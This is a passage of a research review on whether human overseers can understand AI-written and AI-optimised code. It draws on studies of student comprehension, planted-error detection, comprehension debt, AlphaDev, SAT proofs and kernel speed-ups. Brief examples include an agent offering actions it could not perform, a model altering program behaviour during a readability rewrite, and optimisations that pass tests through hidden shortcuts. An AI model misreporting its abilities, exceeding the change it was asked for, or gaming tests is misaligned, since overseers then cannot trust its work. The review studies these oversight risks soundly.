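Reading a sample of changes, or only the riskiest ones, helps only if the reader would recognise a serious fault on seeing it. Readers of machine-written code might miss one for two reasons. The code could be harder to follow than code that people write. Or readers could understand it badly only because they didn't write it, in which case they would have the same trouble with a colleague's program. Clearer code would help more with the first problem than with the second.

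### How difficult the code is

One way to judge how difficult code is to understand is to grade the language features it uses. Temkulkiat, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2026), in *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?*, collected 5,027 Python files from pull requests by three coding agents (GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Devin) and successfully analysed 3,441. Their program, pycefr, grades Python features on the scale language schools use for students, from A1 for beginners to C2 for mastery. An `if` statement is A1 and a list inside another list is A2. A list comprehension, which builds a list in one line, is B2. A metaclass, which controls how Python creates new types of object, is C2.

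Just over 90% of the code the agents added was basic (A1 or A2), and only about 1.5% was advanced (C1 or C2). In 39 projects to which both agents and people contributed, basic constructs made up more than 88% of each group's code. The differences between the groups were statistically significant but tiny.

A reader with elementary Python can therefore say what almost any single construct does, which is most of what makes a line readable. But pycefr doesn't measure how the lines work together or whether the names are accurate. The packing rule that Herrmann and Pallez couldn't understand from its code uses simple constructs, mostly arithmetic. Swapping `<` for `<=` in a permission check can change who gets access, but it doesn't change the pycefr grade.

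The grade can look better as the code gets worse, because every added `if` statement counts as beginner's Python. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build coding agents, most of whom also use them every day. One complained that agents write extremely long functions and keep adding `if` statements instead of reorganising the existing code. Another found the same thousand lines in two places, as well as a function that nothing called.

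The sample is also limited to changes that projects accepted, and it leaves out Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, whose work often appears under the name of the developer using them. It is still good evidence that agents don't confuse readers with unusual Python. If readers struggle, the cause must be the code's structure or their relationship to it.

### A game that students built

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested whether people understand a program after an AI agent has written it. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. A player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or column. The students had 50 minutes to work on three files, one each for the page's structure, its appearance and the game's logic.

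The researchers randomly assigned the students to two groups. One group used an agent that edited their files directly, summarised its changes and let them accept or reject the edits. The other used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only brief help with syntax or generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Nobody told the students they would later have to answer questions about their code.

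The agent group finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Each student then answered up to twelve multiple-choice questions that a language model had tailored to their program. Students could no longer see their programs, except for snippets in the questions.

| Question | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
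| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

The agent group averaged about 67% and the chatbot group about 84%. Most of the difference comes from the row on recognising one's own code, where students who had used the agent did only slightly better than chance. That is a test of memory, though, and an overseer with the code open doesn't need to remember it.

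The results on the questions about purpose are more worrying, because the agent group scored 23 points lower even with the snippet on the screen. One such question showed the function that draws the board and asked whether it starts a new game, rearranges the stored board, saves the board for later or copies the current position to the screen.

There was almost no difference on the questions about changes, which come closest to testing understanding of the whole system. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that students can learn how a website behaves without learning its code. Each student answered at most three such questions, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

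The researchers also gave all the students 20 minutes to extend their own programs, this time with only the chatbot. They had to add a reset button, colour the symbols red and blue, and let players win by occupying all four corners. The two groups did about equally well. In the researchers' statistical model, the agent group gained about 18 percentage points from starting with a more complete program and lost about 20 from understanding it less well.

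Those two figures are less certain than the comparison between the groups, because nobody assigned students to understand their code well or badly. But they suggest that a good program can make up for poor understanding of it, at least when the change is small. A newer agent might compensate further by providing a better starting program, even if its users understood the code no better.

### Which students understood more

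Within the agent group, Balepur and colleagues also found that students tended to understand their game logic better if it took up fewer lines, or if their files had a smaller proportion of comments. The second result is surprising, since comments are meant to explain code.

This group had only 27 students, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. An agent may also write more comments where the code is complicated, so the result is a poor reason to delete comments. One student said that comments made it easy to see where new features should go, but that the rest was much harder to understand because the student had not fully reviewed the code.

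Scores also varied with how students accepted edits. The seven who accepted them one file at a time averaged 78%, while the six who let them through automatically by sending the next request averaged 62%. Both groups were small, and the students who accepted edits file by file had also done better on a web programming quiz beforehand. Their average was still below the chatbot group's.

Students in the agent group generally knew that they understood less. They rated their understanding lower than the chatbot group rated theirs, and across both groups the ratings predicted scores reasonably well. They still preferred the agent, and one said, "I didn't have to think at all."

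The experiment's main limits are its participants, the size of the program and the age of the model. The students were also trying to finish a game and had no reason to study code that already worked. The results therefore show how much people learn about code while an agent writes it for them. An overseer whose task is to review the code might do better.

### Following a model without seeing its mistakes

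A reader who can predict what a component will do may still not notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. Some participants saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

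Participants who saw the short formula were best at predicting its output. But seeing a formula didn't make people follow the model more closely when it was right, and it made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. In one test case, the model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms much too high.

Suppose a formula prices apartments at $1,000 per square foot plus $300,000 per bathroom. A one-bedroom apartment of 700 square feet with three bathrooms comes to $1.6 million. A reader who sees the formula can check every step and confirm that it was followed correctly. Someone who sees only the answer has no steps to check, and may be quicker to doubt that two extra bathrooms add $600,000 to the apartment's value. The researchers tentatively suggest that the details overloaded people.

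These participants were members of the public using a simple formula, so engineers reading programs may behave differently. But code review also requires people to follow details and judge the result at the same time. Before opening the code, a reviewer could write down the right answer for a few unusual cases. When the shop's exchange rate is unavailable, for example, the right answer might be to refuse the sale, and a function that returned a price of zero would then stand out.

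### Learning a skill and understanding a program

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial that may appear to address the same question as the student experiment. In it, 52 developers completed tasks with a Python library that was new to them, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the developers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant saved about two minutes, which was not a statistically significant difference. Developers who left the coding to the assistant did especially badly on the quiz, while those who used it to ask about concepts did much better.

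Shen and Tamkin tested knowledge of the library, which a developer could reuse in other programs. Balepur and colleagues tested knowledge of one particular program. People can have either kind of knowledge without the other. An expert in the library may know nothing about a program that an agent has just written with it, and a novice may work out what that program does by looking up each function but soon forget the functions.

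An overseer's decision today depends on understanding the program, but in the long run that understanding is connected to learning about programming. Students who knew more about web programming understood their own games better, whether they had used the agent or the chatbot. If relying on AI keeps developers from learning, they will probably become worse at understanding the code that agents give them.

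### Comprehension debt

Professional developers sometimes choose to put off understanding code. Lyu and colleagues use the term "comprehension debt" for what results when a team accepts working code before anyone can explain it, change it or maintain it safely. One interviewee said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code", but felt they had to keep going. Another described moving on as long as the code ran, and later not knowing where to start when it needed reorganising.

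In this account, the team knows what it is putting off. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026), a review of 76 articles and posts, mostly by practitioners, found that gaps in understanding can also grow unnoticed. When the code works and the tests pass, nobody has a reason to look for them. One writer says that a failure that takes ten minutes to repair when someone understands the system can take four hours when nobody does.

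Tavantzis and colleagues define the debt as the difference between what a team understands and what its work requires it to understand. By this definition, a team has almost no debt if it doesn't understand a script it will delete tomorrow, but it may have a large debt if it doesn't understand its payment system, even if it has never had to change that system.

Students also accumulate comprehension debt. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) quotes one who struggled with even the simplest syntax when they had to change the code. The study drew on 621 diaries by 207 students, according to *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), which also points out that heavy AI use doesn't necessarily lead to heavy debt. A student who tests and explains everything they accept may have little debt, while a single critical component that nobody understands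 can create a lot.

The usual proposal for preventing the debt is a comprehension gate, a rule that developers may not merge code they can't explain. In one version, the agent quizzes the developer and blocks the change until the developer answers satisfactorily. Another is a quarterly audit, in which a team picks AI-written files that change often and checks whether two engineers can explain each one. Tavantzis and colleagues collected these ideas from practitioners but didn't test them.

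Instead of learning how the code works, some teams give bugs back to the agent and run the tests again. Lyu and colleagues asked 80 people who build coding agents to rate twelve practices, and this one came last, with 54% calling it effective. It can keep a program running, but there is still no person who can tell an overseer how the program works.

A team can also fall behind in understanding its code even when it reviews conscientiously. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used language models to sort 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, then built a theory from the arguments in them. They propose that reviewers who concentrate on intentions and architecture will understand less of the code, however attentive they are, which is a drawback of reading only interfaces. They also propose that tidy code makes reviewers less suspicious,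 so they look less closely. Both propositions are plausible, but they summarise what practitioners believe, and the researchers present them as claims for others to test.

### What reviewers ask, and how confident they are

Reviewers ask fewer questions about agents' code than about human-written code, though they might be expected to ask more if agents' code were harder to understand. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) compared 116,874 conversations in which people reviewed human-written code with 6,519 in which they reviewed agents' code, all from 300 open-source projects. Reviewers sought to understand the code in 31% of their opening comments on human-written code, for example by asking why the author had removed something, and in 17% of their opening comments on agents' code.

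This could mean that the agents' code was clearer, or that reviewers saw little point in asking, since an agent may not have what Naur called the theory of the program and can't remember a design meeting. Reviewers more often told agents what to do. On agents' code, 33% of their comments made a suggestion without asking a question or pointing out a weakness, compared with 12% on human-written code.

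Conversations about agents' code were also 11.8% longer on average, but length isn't a good measure of difficulty either, because the agents often kept replying. In one exchange, an agent offered to create a separate pull request, then said it couldn't create pull requests, and the reviewer asked it to mention that before making such offers.

Surveys address understanding more directly, but they record only what people say they understand. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say…* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publication for software managers. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. When asked about manual review, 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they were mostly checking that the code ran and passed its tests.

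CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if customers think human reviewers can't cope. The 26% includes only respondents who were "very confident", not those who were fairly confident. Reviewers may also miss just as many details in a colleague's change as in an agent's.

In the same survey, 82% said that developers manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it, but only 18% said that reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system. A reviewer could understand every line of a change and still lack that context.

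### Difficult code or an absent author

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) provides the best evidence for separating the two causes. In the study, 35 students, academics and professional developers each received three small Java programming tasks, such as calculating an invoice from the customer type and order size. They solved one task alone, solved another with the help of a language model, and only read the description of the third.

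The researchers then planted errors in the code, such as a plus changed to a minus. They put four into each of the participant's own solutions and five into a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants had to find the errors by reading. Unlike the students with the web game, they had all the code and a description of what it should do.

| Code | Errors found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
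| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with a language model | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

False alarms followed the same order. In code that participants had written, 2.4% of the places they marked as errors were actually correct, compared with 3.4% in code they had produced with the model and 12.7% in code they had never seen.

A language model had written the unfamiliar solutions for two of the three tasks, and the third came from a human-written library. So people were mostly reading machine-written code in both the second and third rows of the table, but they found considerably more errors, in much less time, when they had taken part in producing it. One participant said that the unfamiliar code was easier to understand because a person had written it, though a model had actually written it.

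Participants' memories of the original code help explain the difference. They said they found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering what used to be there, compared with 34% in the code they had produced with the model. Five also said that mistakes they made while programming had taught them where to look.

Participants' ratings of how well they understood the code were useful but coarse. People who gave higher ratings tended to find errors faster, but 18 of the 33 who rated both of their solutions before searching for errors gave them the same rating. Someone who feels equally sure of both solutions may still miss more errors in one of them.

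*Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Programmers worked on an existing codebase with and without GitHub Copilot. They performed better with Copilot but understood the codebase no better. The experiment did not show the loss of understanding that Balepur and colleagues found, perhaps because no participant had the advantage of having written the codebase. However, Oertel and colleagues report that it had only 15 participants, so it could have missed a modest loss.

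The evidence therefore supports the absent author as the main cause, at least for single functions and small programs. The code itself is sometimes a cause too. Eight of Oertel and colleagues' participants, mostly novices, said the model's code was too complicated or used functions they didn't know. The long functions and duplicated code that Lyu and colleagues heard about would matter more in a large program than in one short method. None of these experiments had people review an agent's solution and a stranger's solution to the same task, which would directly measure how much harder the agent's code is to understand.

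Overseers have always had to judge code that other people wrote, but the person who wrote it had the author's advantage and could answer questions. A developer who works closely with a model still has part of that advantage. If an agent works alone, every human reader starts out like the participants with the unfamiliar code, who missed a third of the planted errors in a single short method. They weren't allowed to run the code, and a reviewer with good tests would probably catch more, but most real changes are also much longer than one method.

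## Can people understand optimisations that exceed human skill?

The readers who missed those planted errors were looking at ordinary code that a competent programmer could have written, such as an invoice calculation. An AI system that searches for faster code can produce programs that no expert would have written, and there may never have been anyone who could explain them. Whether readers can learn to understand such a program depends on what the explanation has to contain, which can range from one overlooked fact to a million separate cases.

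### Short tricks that people explained afterwards

Machines were writing surprising code long before language models existed. *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a program that finds the shortest sequence of machine instructions (a processor's elementary steps, such as adding two numbers) for a small job. The program tries every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on until one gives the right answers.

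One task was to compute the signum function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. Most programmers would compare the number with zero and jump to different instructions depending on the result. This typically takes eight instructions, though a clever programmer can do it in six. The superoptimizer found a four-instruction version with no comparisons or jumps. It uses the carry flag, a bit that the processor sets to 1 when an addition or subtraction carries or borrows beyond the leftmost digit.

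| Instruction | Input −5 | Input 0 | Input 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the input | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 0 |
| Take a second number and subtract itself and the carry from it | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract the doubled input and the carry from zero | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 1 |
| Double the second number and add the carry | −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |

Massalin called the logic "really convoluted" but explained it in one paragraph. With that explanation, a sceptical reader can look for an input that breaks the program. One candidate is −2,147,483,648, the lowest number that fits in the register, because doubling it overflows to zero. The program still distinguishes this input from a real zero, because its third instruction also subtracts the carry left over from the second. Massalin's automatic tests wouldn't have caught a failure there, since they covered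 only a few hand-picked inputs and the whole numbers from −1,024 to 1,024. To check the other inputs, Massalin read each program, which was practical because the programs were only about 4 to 13 instructions long.

In another example, the code converts a two-digit decimal number into binary. The computer stores each digit in four bits, so it holds 47 as 16 × 4 + 7, or 71. The obvious method is to separate the digits, multiply the first by ten and add the second. The superoptimizer's code instead divides the first digit's contribution, 64, by 8 and subtracts the result from 71 three times, which gives 47. One line of algebra shows that this works for any first digit d, since 16d − 3 × (16d / 8) = 10d.

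People learned from these programs. Massalin noticed that the same short sequences kept appearing and planned to collect them for programmers to reuse. *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler* (Granlund and Kenner, 1992) applied the idea to a widely used compiler. But people could explain the programs partly because the method could find only short ones. GNU's superoptimizer was usually limited in practice to about five instructions, and the longest sequence it ever produced had seven and took several weeks to find.

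### A line that looks wrong

AlphaDev, a DeepMind system, got further by training a neural network to guide the search. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how it was used to write routines that sort a handful of numbers. Programs call such routines constantly, because they sort long lists by breaking them into short ones. AlphaDev's routine for three numbers had 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. LLVM's standard C++ library, which several million people use, adopted AlphaDev's routines for three, four and five numbers.

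Call the three numbers A, B and C. The code first compares B and C and swaps them if necessary, so that B ≤ C. Later it has to output the smallest of the three. The human version calculates min(A, B, C), but AlphaDev's calculates only min(A, B). This is correct because the earlier comparison ensures that C can't be smaller than B. Read on its own, the line looks like a bug because it ignores C.

If someone copied the end of the routine without the first comparison, the inputs A = 5, B = 9 and C = 2 would produce 5, 9 and 5, losing the 2. A reader can't judge the line without knowing a fact established elsewhere, but the comment "B ≤ C at this point" is enough to explain the trick, and a test can check that the condition holds.

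Another AlphaDev shortcut, in a routine for eight numbers, takes more work to verify. It is correct because four of the values at that point satisfy D ≥ min(A, C), which the reader has to derive from the earlier comparisons. By contrast, AlphaDev's routine for up to four numbers departs further from human practice but is easier to explain. The human version runs a separate routine for each length of list. AlphaDev's version sorts the first three numbers straight away and then, if there is a fourth, inserts it with a simplified routine. The shortest version AlphaDev found had 37 instructions, compared with 66 in the human version.

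It is less clear that AlphaDev's code for sorting three numbers exceeded human skill. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) presents a straightforward human-written routine that ran faster, even though recent compilers turned it into 18 instructions. In one run, after subtracting the overhead of the test, AlphaDev's version took about 6% longer. A reader can tell from the code whether it is correct, but its speed also depends on the processor. An overseer can measure the speed, so they most need an explanation of why the code gives the right answers.

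### Schemes that people can check but not fully explain

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying matrices is a large part of the work in AI and scientific computing. The school method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications, but the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4×4 matrix can be split into four 2×2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks and again within them multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64.

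DeepMind's AlphaTensor reduced the number of multiplications from 49 to 47, but only for a special arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve later found a scheme with 48 that works for complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. Saving one multiplication in 49 matters because the saving repeats at every level when a program divides large matrices into blocks. Matrices with 1,024 rows and columns have five levels, so the number of multiplications falls by about 10%.

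Anyone can check such a scheme by multiplying everything out. One of Strassen's seven products is *a*₁₁(*b*₁₂ − *b*₂₂) and another is (*a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂)*b*₂₂. Adding them cancels the two *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ terms and leaves *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂, the correct top-right entry of the result.

The 48-multiplication scheme works the same way but is too large to follow intuitively. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) prints an equivalent version in full. One of its products multiplies a sum of eight entries from the first matrix by a sum of all 16 entries from the second. This produces 128 terms, and the scheme adds a multiple of each to all 16 entries of the result. Only 32 of these 2,048 contributions belong in the entry they are added to. The other 2,016 have to cancel against contributions from the other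 47 products. A computer can quickly confirm that they do, but this doesn't explain why 48 products are enough.

Dumas and colleagues found part of the explanation by studying transformations that rearrange the 48 products among themselves and leave the scheme as a whole unchanged. A group of 32 such transformations divides the products into a family of 16 and a family of 32, and can turn any product into any other in its family. The whole scheme therefore follows from two products and four basic transformations. The researchers had to check only those six items instead of all 48 products, which made it practical to look for a version without complex numbers. They found one that uses ordinary fractions.

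As with FunSearch's cap sets, people discovered a symmetry in a machine's result and used it. But Dumas and colleagues say that the origins of such symmetries "remain unclear", including in several schemes that people found, such as Strassen's. This gap in understanding therefore existed before AI, though AI may widen it. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) also used AlphaEvolve to study how quickly the number of operations has to grow as matrices get larger.

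An overseer can accept a matrix scheme without knowing why it exists, because they can check with algebra whether it is correct. But that check assumes exact arithmetic, and computers usually round. Dumas and colleagues mention that researchers use the same kind of transformation to make fast matrix methods more accurate, so two algebraically equivalent schemes can have different rounding errors. The overseer must separately check how large those errors can get.

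### A proof with no known short reason

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if *a*² + *b*² = *c*², as 3, 4 and 5 do. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proves that the positive whole numbers cannot be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. Such a division exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for those up to 7,825.

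The proof came from a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. If there is none, it can record the steps that rule out every possibility. *The Science of Brute Force*, an article by Heule and Kullmann, shows how this works on a smaller puzzle. The task is to colour the numbers from 1 to 9 red or blue so that no two different numbers and their sum are all the same colour. Suppose 1 and 3 are blue. Then 2 and 4 must be red, because 1 + 2 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. That makes 6 blue, because 2 + 4 = 6, and so 7 and 9 must be red, because 1 + 6 = 7 and 3 + 6 = 9. But 2 + 7 = 9, and all three are red. This chain rules out 128 of the 512 possible colourings, and six such chains rule out all of them.

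The Boolean Pythagorean triples proof splits the problem into a million cases and takes up almost 200 terabytes. A person could follow any single step, but Heule and colleagues describe such proofs as, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information".

They did find a partial reason. In every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824, 5,180 and 5,865 are in one group, while 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 cannot go in either group. This explanation takes a few seconds to check, but it assumes that those four numbers are always divided this way, and the evidence for that is another computation.

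People can trust the result without reading the whole proof, but they need to trust the program that checked it and the 19 lines of code that turned the question into logical conditions. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a second check, which used a formally verified checker and took 2,608 days of processor time. The result still depends on the 19 lines being correct, but a person can read them.

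*The Science of Brute Force* calls a short, provable statement "alien" if it has only a very long proof. The article argues that for hard questions about safety and security, knowing the answer matters more than understanding it, if people can trust the answer. Engineers use the same brute-force method to show that no input makes a chip misbehave. The proof often uses only a small part of the chip's design, so engineers can also learn from it that the rest is irrelevant to the property they were checking.

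A theorem with a long proof may also have a short one. A SAT solver settled one case of the Erdős discrepancy problem, a question about sequences, with a proof of about a gigabyte. A mathematician later proved the general result with an ordinary mathematical argument. Heule and colleagues left open whether their theorem has a proof that people can read.

### The smallest circuit

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow once imagined a world in which P = NP, meaning that computers could find solutions about as easily as they check them. A computer could then design the smallest possible circuit for planning the shortest route through a list of cities, but people would have no idea why it worked. Ryan Williams, another computer scientist, replied that the computer could also find the shortest proof that the circuit worked. It could do the same for any other true claim about the circuit that had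 a proof of manageable length, and a proof assistant could check these proofs even if nobody could follow them.

Fortnow recounted the exchange in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023) and accepted that people could get an answer to any question about the circuit, even though they might not understand how it worked. The circuit would be highly checkable, but people couldn't grasp the rationale for its design. As with Skalse's medical adviser, somebody would still have to think of the claims to check.

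Fortnow then suggested that powerful AI systems could explain their own decisions. Hungarian pronouns have no gender, so he had asked ChatGPT why it used female pronouns when translating a Hungarian obituary, and it answered that Vera is a woman's name. A commenter asked how he knew this was the real reason, and Fortnow conceded some circular reasoning. His suggestion is much weaker than Williams's reply, because ChatGPT's answer is a post-hoc explanation that no proof assistant can check.

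### Designs that exploit accidents of the hardware

A proof about a circuit applies to a mathematical description of it, which can leave out what makes the real device work. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Adrian Thompson, 1996) describes using artificial evolution to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip that would tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The method makes small random changes to a design and keeps the changes that don't make it perform worse. Every candidate ran on the real chip and did not have to follow the normal rules of digital design.

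The circuit worked almost perfectly and was considerably smaller than a conventional design would have been, but it did worse on another chip of the same model. Heating or cooling the chip changed the frequencies it could tell apart. Some cells had no connection to the rest of the circuit, yet holding their outputs constant made the answer less reliable. Researchers could draw the circuit as a logic diagram, but neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate parts worked. After extensive measurements, their best guess was that the core of the mechanism was a tiny electrical charge building up or draining away somewhere in the chip.

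They could still answer the important question of whether the circuit might suddenly malfunction after months of normal operation. They judged this very unlikely because most of its logic returned to the same fixed state during every cycle of the tone. An overseer could rely on that finding without knowing where the charge was.

Most software is protected from such surprises because it runs on a processor with defined behaviour. Code tuned for one processor can lose some of that protection. Suppose two parts of a program share a number, and an agent removes the instruction that makes the second part wait for the first. On the chip used for testing, the first part might always finish in time, so the program would run faster and still pass every test. It could then fail on a newer chip. A reader could find the fault in the code, because the rules of the programming language require the wait.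 Requiring optimised code to follow those rules is therefore safer than accepting anything that works on the test machine.

### Faster code from AI in 2026

Much of this tuning now involves kernels, small programs that run on the graphics processors used for AI. Compilers have traditionally turned models into fast kernels. Barber (2026) asks in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* whether agents could do that job directly. Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026) investigated in *AI as a Compiler* whether language models could replace the part of a compiler that produces low-level processor code. Databricks' *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a system of agents that writes specialised kernels and puts them through "rigorous validation".

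Suppose one kernel adds 5 to each of a million numbers and a second kernel replaces any negative results with zero. Each kernel reads and writes a million numbers, so together they make four million memory transfers. Merging the kernels, a common optimisation, halves that number, and a reader can see without specialist knowledge that the results stay the same. The reader can check the change quickly if a compiler records it as "merge these two steps", but has to work out that a merge took place if an agent produces only the final processor instructions.

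The developers of TVM, an open-source compiler for AI models, think that agents should still have a compiler to work with. According to Barber, their reason is mostly economic. Searching for fast code takes money and time, so agents shouldn't have to rebuild the same tools each time. If the developers are right, the intermediate steps may remain because they help agents, and people could read them too.

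Agents also speed up more ordinary software. Woolf (2026), in *Writing Rust code that's faster than state-of-the-art libraries*, reports that agents wrote code that runs 2 to 20 times faster than leading alternatives. In January 2025, he had told an older model only to make its code "better". It made the code faster but also added a lot of useless features, which gave readers more to understand. Woolf says the newer results depended on appropriate guardrails and constraints.

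Before each release, Anthropic gives its new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Data Science Dojo reports a speed-up of 69.61 times for the later Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, and that it doesn't mean real training runs go 52 times faster.

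In its account of these results, Anthropic doesn't say whether its engineers could explain the gains. The closest evidence it gives is that many staff thought Claude's code in general was harder for another engineer to understand and build on than human code in late 2025, and about as easy by mid-2026. That opinion covers all of Claude's code, most of which isn't written to run as fast as possible.

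The size of a speed-up is a poor guide to how hard it is to explain. Six changes that each make a program 1.93 times as fast will together make it about 52 times as fast, and each could be as simple as merging two kernels. A large speed-up can also have a simple but unwelcome explanation. The record-breaking database in Stoica's talk was six times faster because it didn't store anything. If engineers can't explain where a speed-up came from, they can't rule out a similar trick that their tests missed.

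### Where most engineering falls

Most optimisations in ordinary engineering probably resemble AlphaDev's shortcut more than the Pythagorean proof. Fast programs tend to avoid repeated work, move less data, or skip a step that an earlier step made unnecessary. A competent engineer can follow the reason for each of these once someone points it out. Engineers also start with a slower program that does the same job, so they can compare the two versions after every change. Large unstructured case analyses do occur, for example in chip verification, but there they are usually evidence that a design is correct rather than the design itself.

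There are reasons not to be too confident about this. The best-known explanations are for very short pieces of code, and researchers are more likely to publish a trick they understand. Even short code can't always be explained, as Herrmann and Pallez found with FunSearch's second packing rule. A long program could contain so many tricks that nobody has time to explain them all. If it has 40 tricks that each depend on a fact established elsewhere, and an engineer needs half an hour to find and confirm each fact, the work will take 20 hours. Any later change to the program could make one of those facts false.

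Engineers could therefore probably explain most individual optimisations, but it is much less certain that they could explain a heavily optimised program as a whole. Researchers could test this on code like Anthropic's by undoing the changes one at a time to measure how much speed each adds, then asking engineers to explain why each change is safe and what it relies on. If the changes that engineers could explain made the code 45 times faster, compared with 52 times for all the changes together, discarding the rest would lose little speed. If they made it only 6 times faster, a company that insisted on explanations would give up most of the gain.

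## Can AI be made to write code that people understand, and at what cost?

A company that wants its engineers to be able to explain AI-written code can ask the AI for clearer code, score the code for clarity, or train a model to write clearly. All three need a working definition of "clear", and the features that are easiest to count, such as comments and short functions, may have little to do with whether a reader understands the program.

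### Asking for clearer code

*Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) reports that AI-written code scored about as well as human-written code on readability, although the result varied by type of task.

A general request may not improve on that. In *Improving Code Comprehension through Cognitive-Load Aware Automated Refactoring for Novice Programmers*, Saha, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, rewrite 974 short Python programs to make them more readable for novices. One of their measures, cognitive complexity, adds a point for each branch or loop and another for each level of nesting, so an `if` inside a loop counts as 2. Cognitive complexity rose for 231 programs and fell for 229.

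The rewriting also made 36 programs fail their tests, often because the model had changed the code to do what the programmer apparently intended. For example, if a function called `avg` returned *a* + *b*, the model might change it to return (*a* + *b*)/2. That could well be a correction, but an overseer who asked for a tidier version of an approved program wouldn't expect its behavior to change.

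The researchers got better results with a more detailed prompt, which limited each function to seven points for branches and loops and banned changes to numbers, text and function names. On another 5,000 programs, failures fell from 182 to 83, and the share of programs that became more complex fell from 29% to 12%. One program that found the *n*th even number handled the first three cases separately, although its general formula already covered them. After the plain request, the model used the formula alone but added a description and a new check on the input. With the stricter prompt, it wrote a single line, `return (n - 1) * 2`.

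Twenty first-semester students then judged some of the programs. Those who saw both the original and rewritten versions rated their ability to identify the key functions at 3.90 out of 5, compared with 2.97 for those who saw only the originals. However, the students were rating themselves, and the first group had an extra version of each program to study.

*GazeCopilot* (Elfares, Çalıklı and Khamis, 2025) tested understanding more directly. It gave 25 developers three deliberately messy Java programs, with meaningless names, duplicated code and overlong methods. The developers said what each program would output and what it was for, had GitHub Copilot rewrite it, and answered the same two questions again.

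When developers wrote their own prompts, their average score out of 2 rose by 0.56. It rose by 1.32 with a fixed prompt that described the eye movements of a struggling reader and ended "Improve the code." It rose by 1.44 with a prompt based on the developer's actual eye movements, the only version that did significantly better than the developers' own prompts.

Part of each gain may come from developers answering the same questions twice, but that doesn't easily explain why the gains differed between methods, because every developer used all three. The experiment is good evidence that AI rewriting can help people understand code. The gain would probably be smaller for code that nobody had deliberately spoiled.

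Repeatedly asking a model to make code more readable has limited value. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) had GPT-5.1 rewrite 230 Java snippets for readability five times in a row. The model changed names, split up methods and removed comments in the early rounds, then changed little after that. Its changes also tapered off when the researchers first replaced the names with meaningless ones. A company could therefore use a model to give a messy program a consistent style. But prompts that focused on names sometimes made the model switch back and forth between them, and each round carried a small risk of breaking the code.

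Deleting comments can also remove the only record of why a rule exists, such as the reason not to give tetracycline to young children. Little is lost when a comment only says what the next line does. Peitek and colleagues recommend protecting comments that are valuable to people.

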